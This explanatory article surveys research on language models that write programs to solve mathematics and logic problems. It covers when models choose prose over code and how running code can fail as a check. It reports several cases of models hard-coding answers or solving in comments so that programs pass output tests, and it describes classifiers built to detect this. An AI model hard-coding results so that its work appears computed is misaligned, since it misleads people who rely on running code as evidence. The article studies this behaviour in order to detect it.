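# When language models reason in prose instead of code on harder problems, and what this means for checking their programs

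## How models solve problems with code, and what running the code guarantees

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A model can work through a mathematics or logic problem in ordinary language, or it can write a short program that a computer runs to calculate the answer. The second method, called program-aided reasoning, dates in its present form from late 2022. It arose because models that could plan a solution quite well were still bad at arithmetic.

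Anyone can also read a program, run it again or give it different numbers, whereas prose can only be read. But this helps only if the code computes the answer. Some models solve the problem in prose first, in the program's comments or in text before the code, and then write code that just returns the result. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models do this more often as problems get harder. The answer matters to anyone who treats a running program as evidence of sound logic.

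### The first program-aided methods

The starting point was chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. The user puts a few questions with worked solutions before a new question, and the model imitates them by writing out its steps before its answer. This raised accuracy, but the model still had to do every calculation itself. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports that models make arithmetic errors, especially with large numbers, cannot solve problems such as cubic equations, and are inefficient at repeating an operation many times. If a model gets each addition right nine times in ten, its chance of getting fifty in a row right is under 1%.

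In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) replaced the worked solutions with small Python programs. Each example in their prompt pairs a question with a program and leaves out the final answer. Given these examples and a new question, the model writes a similar program. A Python interpreter runs it, and the output is the answer. The model reads the problem and breaks it into steps, while the interpreter does the arithmetic.

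Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of the time, solved 72.0% of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, when it wrote programs this way, and 65.6% with chain-of-thought prompting. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, prose reasoning fell to about 23% and programs fell to about 61%. They read 25 pairs of prose solutions by hand, and in 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical for the small and the large numbers, so the failures came mostly from the arithmetic rather than the plan. On a task about rows of coloured objects, the programs stayed close to 100% accuracy as the rows grew longer, while the accuracy of prose reasoning became erratic and declined. These results suggest that models gain most from code on harder problems.

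Chen and colleagues published a method with the same division of labour shortly afterwards, adding a library for symbolic algebra so that a program could state an equation and have the library solve it. When they tried this still-new method with only an instruction and no worked examples, they found that the model could "fall back to generating a reasoning chain in comments rather than in the program". A comment is text inside a program that the computer ignores when it runs the program, and in Python it begins with the character "#". To discourage comments, they lowered the model's score for that character by 2 each time it chose a token, which divides the odds of choosing it by about seven. They report that this greatly improved performance.

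*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), the third of these early papers, was motivated by a different problem, that a chain of thought may look like an explanation of the answer without being one. In one example, a model works through a question about a boy selling his Lego sets. The written steps end with a sum of $200, but the model gives the answer as 0, a number that appears nowhere in the steps. In the paper's method, the model first translates the problem into a mixture of comments and code, using Python for arithmetic and more specialised languages for logic and planning. An interpreter or planner then runs the code to get the answer. With Codex, the method beat chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten datasets. The exception was a set of trivia-like questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, where the difficulty is mostly in knowing the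 facts and there is little to compute.

These results come from models several generations old, and the advantage of programs over prose was already shrinking when the final versions of the papers came out. Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4, which solved 97.2% of GSM8K problems with programs and 92.0% with prose.

### Comments, names and intermediate steps

Two of the three early prompts deliberately mixed English with code. One example from *PAL* begins with the comment "Roger started with 5 tennis balls", followed by the line `tennis_balls = 5`. A model that learns from such examples will write comments too, so comments alone don't indicate a problem.

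Gao and colleagues tested whether the comments helped by removing them. On the coloured objects and a set of date puzzles, accuracy dropped slightly but stayed above that of chain-of-thought prompting. When they also replaced the variable names with random characters, accuracy fell below that of chain-of-thought prompting. Their prompts for word problems had no such comments, because adding them had brought no further benefit, so for those they tested adding comments to programs with single-letter variable names. Programs with single-letter names alone solved 59.0% of GSM8K. Adding comments raised this to 69.0%, and meaningful names without comments reached 71.8%. The model evidently needs some English to keep track of what each quantity stands for, but a name like `money_left` works about as well as a comment.

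Lyu and colleagues found much the same on three of the four datasets they examined. On the fourth, where the task is to work out how two people in a short story are related, a single introductory comment that a program would answer the subquestions below made a difference of 31.3 percentage points. The interpreter ignores comments, but a comment can still have a large effect on the model, because the model writes each line of code with the comment in its context.

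This is also the usual explanation of why writing out steps helps at all. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits how much it can do if it must answer at once. Writing out the steps gives it more computation with every token and lets it look back at each partial result.

Two early papers tested whether models benefit from writing a program in steps. Gao and colleagues asked the model for the whole solution as a one-line expression, such as `5 + 2 + 2`, instead of a program with one line per step. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. (They describe this as a fall to the level of answering with no reasoning, but their own figure for that is 19.7%.) Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 71.6% to 45.8%, and a much smaller one on an easier set of word problems. The interpreter does the arithmetic equally well for one line or ten, so the steps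 must have helped the model write the right program.

Writing out the steps of a program did not help the model run it. When Gao and colleagues had the model write the full stepwise program and then predict the output itself, which is called simulated execution, it scored 23.2%.

### One problem, four programs

Of the integers from 1 to 1000, 400 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. There are 500 even numbers and 200 multiples of 5. Subtracting both counts from 1000 removes the 100 multiples of 10 twice, so we add them back once: 1000 − 500 − 200 + 100 = 400. A model might write any of the four Python programs below to find this number. Each takes the upper limit as an input. In Python, `//` divides and drops the remainder, `%` gives the remainder, and `!=` means "is not equal to".

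```python
def by_formula(limit):
    twos = limit // 2
    fives = limit // 5
    tens = limit // 10
    return limit - twos - fives + tens

def by_loop(limit):
    count = 0
    for n in range(1, limit + 1):
        if n % 2 != 0 and n % 5 != 0:
            count = count + 1
    return count

def by_comment(limit):
    # 500 of the integers are even and 200 are multiples of 5.
    # 100 are multiples of both, so add those back once.
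    # 1000 - 500 - 200 + 100 = 400
    return 400

def bare(limit):
    return 400
```

All four return 400 for a limit of 1000, so they pass a test that compares outputs with the correct answer. For a limit of 1200, the correct count is 1200 − 600 − 240 + 120 = 480.

| Program | Limit 1000 | Limit 1200 | What the interpreter works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `by_formula` | 400 | 480 | the three divisions and the sum |
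| `by_loop` | 400 | 480 | the whole count, one integer at a time |
| `by_comment` | 400 | 400 | nothing |
| `bare` | 400 | 400 | nothing |

The reasoning in `by_comment` is sound and is the same as in `by_formula`, but the model did the arithmetic itself and gave the interpreter only the result. Both `by_comment` and `bare` contain a hard-coded answer, which is a result that the model wrote into the program as a constant.

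Gao and colleagues relied on this difference when they built their large-number version of GSM8K, which needed correct answers for more than a thousand altered questions. When a program had solved the original question, they changed its starting value, ran it again and used the new output as the correct answer. This procedure assumes that a program that gives the right answer also solves the problem correctly, which they admit is not guaranteed. They read 25 of the programs and found no faults, but a `return 400` in any of the others would have put a wrong answer in the answer key.

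Running the program on a different input can also miss a bug. If `by_loop` had `range(1, limit)` instead of `range(1, limit + 1)`, the loop would never examine the limit itself, because Python stops one short of the second number. The results at 1000 and 1200 would still be correct, since both numbers are even and do not belong in the count. At 1201, the program would return 480 instead of 481.

### What execution guarantees

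Running a program guarantees that its output follows from its executable lines. This rules out the kind of mismatch seen in the Lego example, where the prose led to one number and the answer was another. Lyu and colleagues base their claim to faithfulness on this guarantee, because the answer is whatever the code outputs.

This guarantee covers only the step from code to answer, not how the model arrived at the code. Lyu and colleagues themselves describe that earlier translation step as still opaque. `bare` satisfies the guarantee in full, because its output follows from its one executable line, but that line contains nothing about integers, 2 or 5.

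Running the code also doesn't check whether the model translated the problem into code correctly. If `by_loop` used `or` in place of `and`, it would count the integers that are not divisible by both 2 and 5, and would return 900 without an error. Gao and colleagues say the answer is accurate "given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a symbolic solver for logic problems, likewise describes the reasoning as faithful only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

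The failures show how much depends on that condition. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers to numerical questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program used the wrong values, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. Lyu and colleagues sorted 100 errors on GSM8K. In 49 the model had posed a wrong subquestion, and in 12 it had misread the problem. One of these problems compares a breakfast that takes off 1.25 pounds a week with one that puts on 1.75, and asks for the difference in weight after five weeks. The answer is 15 pounds, but the model's code did not give the loss and the gain opposite signs. A program that simply subtracts one rate from the other does the arithmetic correctly and gets 2.5. Running the code does catch one kind of mistake. Some of the 24 errors classed as "wrong code" involved an undefined variable, which stops the program with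 an error message.

Translation can also leave out facts that a human reader would assume. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. The solver returns "uncertain" when asked whether Harry gains knowledge, because the translation left out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists the same weakness and describes systems that translate a problem several times and take the most frequent answer. Repeating the translation ought to help with random slips, but it will not help with a misreading that the model makes every time.

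Finally, running the code does not check the comments. Changing the 500 in `by_comment` to 700 would leave the output at 400. A comment may be false, or it may be true but unrelated to the code beneath it. A program can also depend on an unchecked claim in a comment. In one example from Lyu and colleagues, the model is asked whether a pear would sink in water. It first writes in comments that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water 1, then copies both figures into the program as facts. The solver compares 0.6 with 1 and returns "no". Running the program guarantees that the comparison is correct, but not the pear's density, which comes from the model's memory.

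### Three behaviours that look alike

The claim that a model "reasons in text instead of code" can mean several things, and the four programs help to distinguish them.

In the simplest case, the model answers in prose. It writes out steps such as "there are 500 even numbers" and concludes that the answer is 400. There is no program to run, so nobody will mistake the answer for a program's output.

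Good code can include reasoning in its comments. The comments from `by_comment` could be placed above the body of `by_formula`, and the program would still return 480 for a limit of 1200. The early prompts taught this format. The reasoning is a problem only when it replaces the computation, and a reader has to check the executable lines to find out whether it does.

A program can hard-code its answer without containing any comments, as `bare` does. Suppressing the "#" character, as Chen and colleagues did, discourages reasoning in comments but doesn't stop a model from writing `return 400`. Constants alone aren't a sign of hard-coding, because every program for a word problem contains some that the problem supplies. One of the examples in *PAL* counts the vegetables in a list of household objects by writing down two potatoes, one cauliflower and so on, and adding them up. The model identifies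 the vegetables and the interpreter does the sum, which seems a fair division of the work.

The distinction affects what an experiment can show. A study that counts how often a model writes a program will score `bare` as code, and one that checks only outputs will mark it correct.

The line between solving in prose and solving in code is even less clear for current reasoning models, because they write a long reasoning trace before answering and can solve the problem there. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three such models at scheduling, planning and logic puzzles. The models were instructed to let the program solve the problem, but 85% of the traces contained some solving in prose, usually all the way to a complete answer. Most programs then computed the answer again from scratch. Of the 1,791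 that ran, 47 had hard-coded answers, and 40 of those came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one task in Python.

Amonkar and colleagues place two kinds of program between hard-coded and independent ones. A partly fixed program computes the answer but has some of the trace's decisions written into it. In the running example this would be `return limit - 500 - 200 + 100`, which is right when the limit is 1000 and gives 600 when it is 1200. A steered program searches, but in an order that leads it to the answer the model already had. A language model sorted the programs. A human checked 40 of its labels while seeing the model's evidence and agreed with 38, so the small categories are approximate.

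As expected, the output check on the hard-coded programs effectively tested whether the prose answer was correct. All 26 programs with a correct prose answer passed, and all 19 with a wrong one failed.

Telling the models more firmly not to solve the problem in the trace reduced the habit by about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues then replaced the values in each problem with placeholders, which the program received only at run time. This eliminated 97% of the solving in prose without reducing accuracy. It works like the change from 1000 to 1200, but made before the model writes the program, because a model that has not yet seen the limit cannot write `return 400`.

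## GPT Code Interpreter on multiplication and the Game of 24

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't say whether it should write a program. If the model has a code interpreter, a tool that runs the model's code and returns the output to it, the model chooses whether to use the tool. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) studied how OpenAI's models made this choice. Its lead author, Yongchao Chen, is not the Chen who co-wrote *Program of Thoughts*. The paper came out in October 2024, and a revised version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Its findings are about GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and other models of that time.

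### Tasks, models and methods

Chen and colleagues picked 14 tasks that a program can solve, though some of the programs are hard to write. Five are mathematical, including multiplication, the Game of 24 and GSM-Hard, Gao and colleagues' set of word problems with large numbers. Four are logic puzzles, such as working out a date from a few sentences. In the other five, the model plans the movements of robots, stacks blocks, assigns lifters to heavy boxes or counts the letters in a word. Each task had more than 300 trials.

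The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, o1-preview, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B. Only the first three had a code interpreter. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was tested on only five of the tasks, chosen because it still did poorly on them.

The researchers compared seven existing ways of steering a model towards code or prose. In the first, they gave the model only the question. In the next three, they told it to use only prose, to use only code, or to reason step by step and then write code. For two more, they used a long prompt on when to suggest code, taken from AutoGen, a framework for getting several models to work together. They put this prompt next to the question in one and in the system prompt, where developers keep standing instructions, in the other. In the seventh, they gave the plain question to the code interpreter.

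They also tried three methods of their own. In the first, they told the models that had an interpreter to use code. In the second, a model answered once in prose and once in code, then combined the two answers. In the third, the model scored its confidence in each approach and used the one with the higher score.

For methods without an interpreter, the researchers extracted the program from the model's response and ran it with a 30-second limit. Unlike a model with an interpreter, a model tested this way does not receive its program's output and cannot correct the program.

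For 12 of the tasks, the appendix divides the answers into correct code, wrong code, correct prose and wrong prose. This breakdown shows how often each model chose to write a program, but not what the program did.

### Multiplication

Multiplication is a convenient test because adding digits makes it harder and the program is trivial to write. With the interpreter available and no hint about which method to use, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in prose and very large numbers correctly with a program. Its errors were on mid-sized numbers, which it often multiplied in prose even though they were too long for it to do so reliably.

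Over the whole set, GPT-4o wrote a program for 77% of the problems, and every program gave the correct answer. It answered the other 23% in prose, getting 7% of the whole set right and 16% wrong. Its overall accuracy was therefore 84%, and all of its mistakes came from answering in prose instead of code.

On this task, GPT-4o used code more as the problems got harder, which is the opposite of the claim that models turn to prose on hard problems. However, it switched to code too late.

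The totals also suggest that GPT-4o's choice between prose and code followed difficulty less closely than this account implies. Without an interpreter, it solved 37% of the multiplication problems in prose. If it had kept prose for the easiest 23% when it had the interpreter, it should have got nearly all of those right, but it got fewer than a third of its prose answers right. Perhaps it used code on some easy problems and prose on some hard ones, or wrote out less of its working when it had the interpreter. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this.

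GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, which the paper treats as the smaller models, scored 100% with the interpreter. They were much worse than GPT-4o at multiplying in prose, but according to the appendix they wrote a program every time.

### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player combines a few given numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. For 1, 4, 6 and 12, one solution is (6 − 4) × 12 × 1.

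Chen and colleagues varied the difficulty of the Game of 24 by changing how many numbers the model had to combine. Four numbers can go in 24 different orders, with 64 ways to choose the three operations and five ways to place the brackets. That makes 7,680 expressions, many of them equivalent. With five numbers there are 430,080. A short program can try every expression for four numbers almost instantly, whereas someone working in prose has to make good guesses.

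GPT-4o answered every problem in this task in prose, without using the interpreter, and got 18% right. The researchers expected it to switch to code eventually, as it had in multiplication. They say that in further tests it did so only when the complexity of the problems became "exceedingly high". They left these tests out of the paper, so there are no figures for how complex the problems were when it switched or whether switching helped.

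The two smaller models wrote programs and did far better. Chen and colleagues say that both used code more often as the problems got harder, but this rise doesn't appear in the totals, which list all of their answers as code.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication: correct when told to use prose | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| Multiplication: correct with the interpreter | 84% | 100% | 100% |
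| Multiplication: share of interpreter answers in code | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Game of 24: correct when told to use prose | 23% | 16% | 4% |
| Game of 24: correct with the interpreter | 18% | 62% | 92% |
| Game of 24: share of interpreter answers in code | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the Game of 24, the ranking of the models reverses completely once they have the interpreter. Researchers call this inverse scaling because larger models normally do better. Chen and colleagues call the reversal "astonishing", and other writers have repeated the finding in general terms. For example, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, describes less capable models as more inclined to use the interpreter and more accurate as a result.

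With the interpreter, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o only on these two tasks and lost on the other 12. It used code more often than GPT-4o on most tasks, but this usually didn't help. Using code can also hurt, as it did for GPT-4o-mini on Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth. The model scored 98% when it had only the question and answered in prose. With the interpreter, it wrote programs for 80% of the puzzles, and its score fell to 59%.

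### Text-like code

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 both answered the Game of 24 entirely in code, yet one scored 62% and the other 92%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of code each model wrote, and give an example with the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12.

GPT-4o-mini guessed an expression and wrote code to evaluate it. When this failed, it announced that (12 − 6) × 4 + 1 was a valid solution and checked that, but the result is 25. It then proposed (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), which is 13. Each of these programs amounted to something like this:

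```python
# One valid expression is (12 - 6) * 4 + 1 = 24
result = (12 - 6) * 4 + 1
print(result)
```

GPT-3.5 wrote a program that went through the possible orders and operations until it found a combination that worked. A complete version of such a search, written here for four numbers, needs only a few more lines:

```python
from itertools import permutations, product

def search(numbers):
    for a, b, c, d in permutations(numbers):
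        for p, q, r in product("+-*/", repeat=3):
            for attempt in (f"(({a}{p}{b}){q}{c}){r}{d}",
                            f"({a}{p}({b}{q}{c})){r}{d}",
                            f"({a}{p}{b}){q}({c}{r}{d})",
                            f"{a}{p}(({b}{q}{c}){r}{d})",
                            f"{a}{p}({b}{q}({c}{r}{d}))"):
                try:
                    if abs(eval(attempt) - 24) < 1e-6:
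                        return attempt
                except ZeroDivisionError:
                    pass
```

The first program is text-like code, which records or checks guesses made in prose but does not search for or compute the answer. The model has to find the solution, and the interpreter only does arithmetic that the model could probably have done. The second program finds the solution and will work on any other four numbers that have one.

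Unlike a hard-coded answer, text-like code can reveal a mistake when it is run. After the interpreter returned 25, GPT-4o-mini could reject its guess and try again. This may partly explain why it did so much better with the interpreter than in prose, though the paper doesn't say how many of the model's programs were text-like. Chen and colleagues say that GPT-4o-mini wrote text-like code more often than GPT-3.5, but they give only one pair of examples and no count. A follow-up project, *CodeSteer* (2025), reports that models often write such code and adds an automatic check for signs of real searching or calculation.

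### Telling the models to use code

If GPT-4o's mistake was not using code, telling it to use code should help. Chen and colleagues added the sentence "Use code to answer the following question" and compared the results with those for a matching instruction to use text. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on half of the tasks, and what it did when it had the interpreter and could choose between code and text.

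| Task (GPT-4o) | Told to use prose | Told to use code | Free to choose, with interpreter | Share of free answers in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 38% | 100% | 84% | 77% |
| Counting letters | 71% | 100% | 89% | 90% |
| Planning a robot's path | 44% | 71% | 54% | 100% |
| GSM-Hard | 80% | 82% | 79% | 84% |
| Logical Deduction | 91% | 79% | 82% | 0% |
| Date Understanding | 88% | 64% | 76% | 57% |
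| Game of 24 | 23% | 5% | 18% | 0% |

Telling the model to use code gave perfect scores on multiplication and letter counting, but telling it to reason in prose gave better scores on nine of the 14 tasks. The two instructions averaged almost the same across all 14 tasks, 80.3 for code and 79.9 for prose, when each score was taken relative to the best method for that task.

GPT-4o didn't always follow these instructions either, although the paper states that the models always did. On Blocksworld, where the task is to plan how to restack a set of blocks, it answered 93% of the problems in prose after being told to use code.

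The Game of 24 result is the strange one, since a program is clearly the better tool. Chen and colleagues found in the models' outputs that the instruction tended to produce text-like code. In their example, GPT-3.5 has the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6. It tries a few combinations in prose, several of them with false arithmetic, and concludes that (6 − 1) × (4 − 3) = 24. It then writes a program to print this, but the program evaluates the expression correctly and prints that it equals 5, which becomes the final answer. Without the instruction, GPT-3.5 had written a proper search.

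Counting how often a model writes code can be misleading. When told to use code, GPT-4o wrote a program for every Game of 24 problem, and 95% of these programs gave a wrong answer. When given the AutoGen prompt next to the question, it again wrote a program every time, and 88% were right. Only the wording of the request had changed.

| Game of 24, correct answers | Told to use prose | Told to use code | AutoGen prompt with question | Interpreter | Interpreter, told to use code |
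|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 5% | 88% | 18% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 9% | 13% | 62% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 12% | 91% | 92% | 6% |
| o1-preview | 69% | 82% | 69% | no interpreter | no interpreter |

The last two columns are the fairest to compare, because the models have the interpreter in both and only the instruction differs. GPT-3.5 fell from 92% to 6%, although it wrote code every time in both cases. GPT-4o rose from 18% to 63% as it moved from prose to code. o1-preview, which had no interpreter, also did better when told to use code than when told to use prose.

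The researchers tested two other prompts asking for code, one of which told the model to begin its answer with a Python block. The average scores across the tasks barely changed, but an average can hide large changes on individual tasks. The AutoGen results also show that wording that works for one model can fail for another, since GPT-4o-mini scored only 13% with the prompt that raised GPT-3.5's score to 91%.

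Answering in both code and prose and then combining the answers gave the best average of the ten methods. It used about 3,700 tokens per problem, compared with about 600 for asking the question alone. With this method, GPT-4o still scored only 33% on the Game of 24, well below the AutoGen prompt's score.

### Three explanations

Chen and colleagues offer three reasons why models avoid code or do badly with it. None of the experiments isolates any one of them.

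Their main explanation is overconfidence: GPT-4o reasons better in prose than the smaller models, so it relies too much on prose instead of using code, whereas the smaller models use code as the safer option. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini writes more text-like code than GPT-3.5 for the same reason. They infer this from the models' choices and did not measure the models' confidence or compare it with their accuracy.

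The paper comes closest to testing whether overconfidence in prose explains the results when it has each model score its confidence in code and in prose out of ten. If that explanation were right, GPT-4o should have preferred prose and the smaller models should have preferred code, but the reverse happened. On the Game of 24, GPT-4o answered 68% of the problems in code, and the two smaller models answered 3% each. On multiplication, GPT-4o used code for 81% of the problems, GPT-4o-mini for 33% and GPT-3.5 for 15%. The test is imperfect because the models had no interpreter and the prompt told them to start with prose if the scores were close. The paper also doesn't report the scores. Still, the results count against the idea that the smaller models wrote code because they had little confidence in their prose.

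A learned response to the type of question may explain the choice between code and prose better than a judgement about each problem. With the interpreter, GPT-4o-mini answered every problem in code on seven tasks and every problem in prose on three others, including GSM-Hard, where the large numbers make code useful. OpenAI may have trained its models differently in when to use the tool, but the paper contains no evidence about their training.

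The second explanation is that some programs are hard to write. In the box-lifting task, the model might have to assign five lifters to 20 boxes so that they lift everything in at most eight steps. The paper shows a GPT-4o program for this problem that never finishes, although the model's prose answer was at least partly correct. The scores fit this explanation quite well, since a stronger model may be able to write programs that GPT-4o can't. GPT-4o got 57% in prose and 30% in code, while o1-preview, a stronger model, got 56% and 86%.

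Finally, the researchers argue that code weakens the model's reasoning by restricting what it can write. In their example from Date Understanding, Jane left her job on 20 March 2020, 176 days have passed, and the question asks for the date one year before today. In prose, GPT-4o counted forward to 12 September 2020 and correctly answered 12 September 2019. In code, it wrote a program that subtracted a year from the computer's current date, ignoring the date and the 176 days given in the question.

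This example doesn't support the argument very well. The model had to plan in ordinary language before writing the program, and its plan already began with getting today's date. The program then carried out the plan. The mistake was in the translation step, since Python can easily add 176 days to a date. Being asked for code may have led the model to think of the usual way programs find the date, but that doesn't mean code couldn't express the reasoning. Other researchers dispute how much a required format harms reasoning in general. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that having a model reason in code without running it changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points.

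### Whether newer models still do this

Models can now do much more arithmetic in prose if they write enough of it. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did very badly at multiplication with little or no reasoning, and improved only when they could write a long trace, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones. Between these sizes, a quick answer will often still be wrong. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) warns that a model with a calculator may work out a small multiplication itself and make a mistake.

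Stronger models have not turned out to use less code. *From Proof to Program* (2025) gave models a code interpreter and mathematics problems selected to encourage its use. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, and reasoning models in general used the interpreter far more than the others.

Whether models use tools more on harder problems still depends on the model. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, sorted the GSM8K word problems separately for each model, counting a problem as complex if the model solved it less than half the time without tools. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 tool calls per simple problem and 0.20 per complex one. Gemini 3 Pro hardly differed, at 0.86 and 0.88. Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer calls on complex problems, 0.33 compared with 0.44 on simple ones, even though having tools raised its accuracy on the complex problems from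 23% to 69%. On average, the leading models used tools very slightly more on complex problems.

Zeng and colleagues mostly found models calling tools for problems they could already solve, the opposite of the fault in the 2024 paper. But on problems they almost never got right without tools, some models, including Gemini 3 Pro, often failed to call one. Zeng and colleagues think these models wrongly believed they had already found the answer. Like the earlier overconfidence explanation, this is inferred from the models' behaviour.

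Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, came closer to testing it. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.5, whether they needed help with a problem, and compared the replies with how the models did without a tool. The tasks included multiplication with a calculator and web searches. The models often misjudged whether they needed help, which led to wasted calls and to calls that made the answer worse. Poor judgement about tools therefore seems real and lasting, but it doesn't always mean relying too much on prose.

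A model can also use the tool and then disregard the result. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes reasoning models that start a difficult calculation in prose, turn to code late and then recheck the program's output without code. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined four models on four sets of difficult problems. In every case, at least 15% of the errors came from a model rejecting its tool's correct result and keeping its own wrong answer.

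## Programs for school and competition mathematics

A model that is required to write a program can still work the problem out in comments or return an answer without showing any work. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) sorted the programs that five models wrote for mathematics problems and observed that GPT-4o-mini often solved harder problems in comments.

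The paper first came out in April 2025. In July the researchers revised it and renamed it *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics*, and it appeared in the proceedings of a workshop in Vienna. The April version calls a program "grounded" if it rests on a mathematical rule, while the July version uses the term "sound" reasoning. According to the April abstract, the share of grounded programs halved on harder problems and the share of ungrounded ones doubled. The July abstract omits this and reports only that all the models wrote fewer sound programs as problems got harder. The percentages below are from the April version.

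### Six kinds of program

The researchers first read 300 randomly chosen programs. They divided each one into a part that copies facts from the question into variables, a part that processes them, and a part that returns the result. The processing part determines which of six classes the program belongs to.

| Class | What the program does | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | calls a library function for the mathematical idea | yes |
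| Primitive | uses only basic operations, because the problem needs nothing more | yes |
| From-scratch | contains its own version of something a library offers | yes |
| Brute force | tries every possible value, with no mathematics to guide the search | no |
| Disorganized | takes incoherent steps, often with unused or undefined variables | no |
| No logic | returns a result without any processing | no |

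Suppose the question asks for the smallest number that both 12 and 18 divide, which is 36. These four programs, written here as illustrations, belong to four of the classes:

```python
import math

def conceptual(a, b):
    return math.lcm(a, b)

def from_scratch(a, b):
    x, y = a, b
    while y != 0:
        x, y = y, x % y
    return a * b // x

def brute_force(a, b):
    n = 1
    while n % a != 0 or n % b != 0:
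        n = n + 1
    return n

def no_logic(a, b):
    # 12 = 2 * 2 * 3 and 18 = 2 * 3 * 3,
    # so the smallest common multiple is 2 * 2 * 3 * 3 = 36.
    return 36
```

Reasoning in comments counts as "no logic", however good it is, because the labelling instructions prohibit giving a comment any label. Of the four programs in the first section, `by_formula` would be "primitive", `by_loop` would be "brute force", and `by_comment` and `bare` would be "no logic".

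The word "ungrounded" is misleading for the class of `by_loop`, and "unsound" is more so, because an exhaustive search gives the right answer whenever it covers all the candidates and tests them correctly. `brute_force` above may be slow, but it is correct for any two positive whole numbers, and a reader can check it without knowing Euclid's algorithm, which `from_scratch` uses. GPT-3.5 succeeded at the Game of 24 with this kind of search. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Dai and colleagues, 2025) treats brute force more neutrally, as one way to solve a brainteaser that a creative insight could also solve in fewer steps.

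A program can also count as grounded when the model did much of the work outside the code. In one example from the labelling instructions, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers that add up to 12, one twice the other. The program sets `x = 4` and `y = 8` and then calls `math.gcd(x, y)`. The instructions label the call as conceptual, although the model solved the equations outside the code and wrote in the results. The line-by-line labels record this work, but the six classes don't.

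One program finds the least common multiple of 4 and 13 by computing `4 * 13`. Multiplying is enough, according to a comment in the code, because the two numbers share no factors. The researchers labelled this program "no logic". That seems harsh, because the program does calculate the answer, and only the reason for the calculation is in the comment.

### A classifier based on the program's structure

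Reading every program by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers trained a classifier. Two of them labelled 300 programs, using 210 for training and 90 for testing. They first tried giving each program a single label but often disagreed, so they switched to labelling each line and combining the labels with a simple rule. With this method, they agreed on 93% of the lines and on the class of every program in a set of 50 that both labelled independently.

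The classifier works from the program's abstract syntax tree, the structured form that Python builds from the text before running it. Each function call, loop and operation has its own place in the tree. For each program, Al-Khalili and colleagues counted:

- function calls
- import statements
- built-in operations, such as `+` and `<`
- control statements, such as `if` and `for`
- variables that the program defines but does not use, or uses but does not define.

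They then trained a decision tree, which classifies each program by applying up to five successive tests to these counts. For example, a program that imports a library and calls a function from it is likely to be conceptual.

They compared the classifier with a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini set to high reasoning effort, received a description of the six classes and had to choose one for each program.

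| Compared with human labels | Syntax-tree classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Programs given the right class | 81% | 73% |
| Conceptual programs found | 100% | 88% |
| No-logic programs found | 68% | 37% |
| Disorganized programs found | 16% | 25% |
| Programs labelled primitive that really were | 72% | 56% |

With 90 test programs, the difference between 81% and 73% is about seven programs, so another sample could easily have given a smaller gap. The difference on no-logic programs matters more, because the model judge missed nearly two-thirds of them. The researchers looked at some of its mistakes and found that it tended to treat copying numbers from the question as part of the logic. A program that begins with `a = 12` and `b = 18` and then returns 36 looks as if it uses the numbers in a calculation. The classifier is less prone to this mistake because the operations are missing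 from the tree.

The classifier doesn't account for what a program is meant to do. The text-like code from the Game of 24, which evaluates a guess such as (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, contains a few operations and no loop. The classifier would probably label this code primitive and therefore grounded, and label a proper search for the answer brute force and therefore ungrounded. These labels would have to be swapped to show whether the code found the answer.

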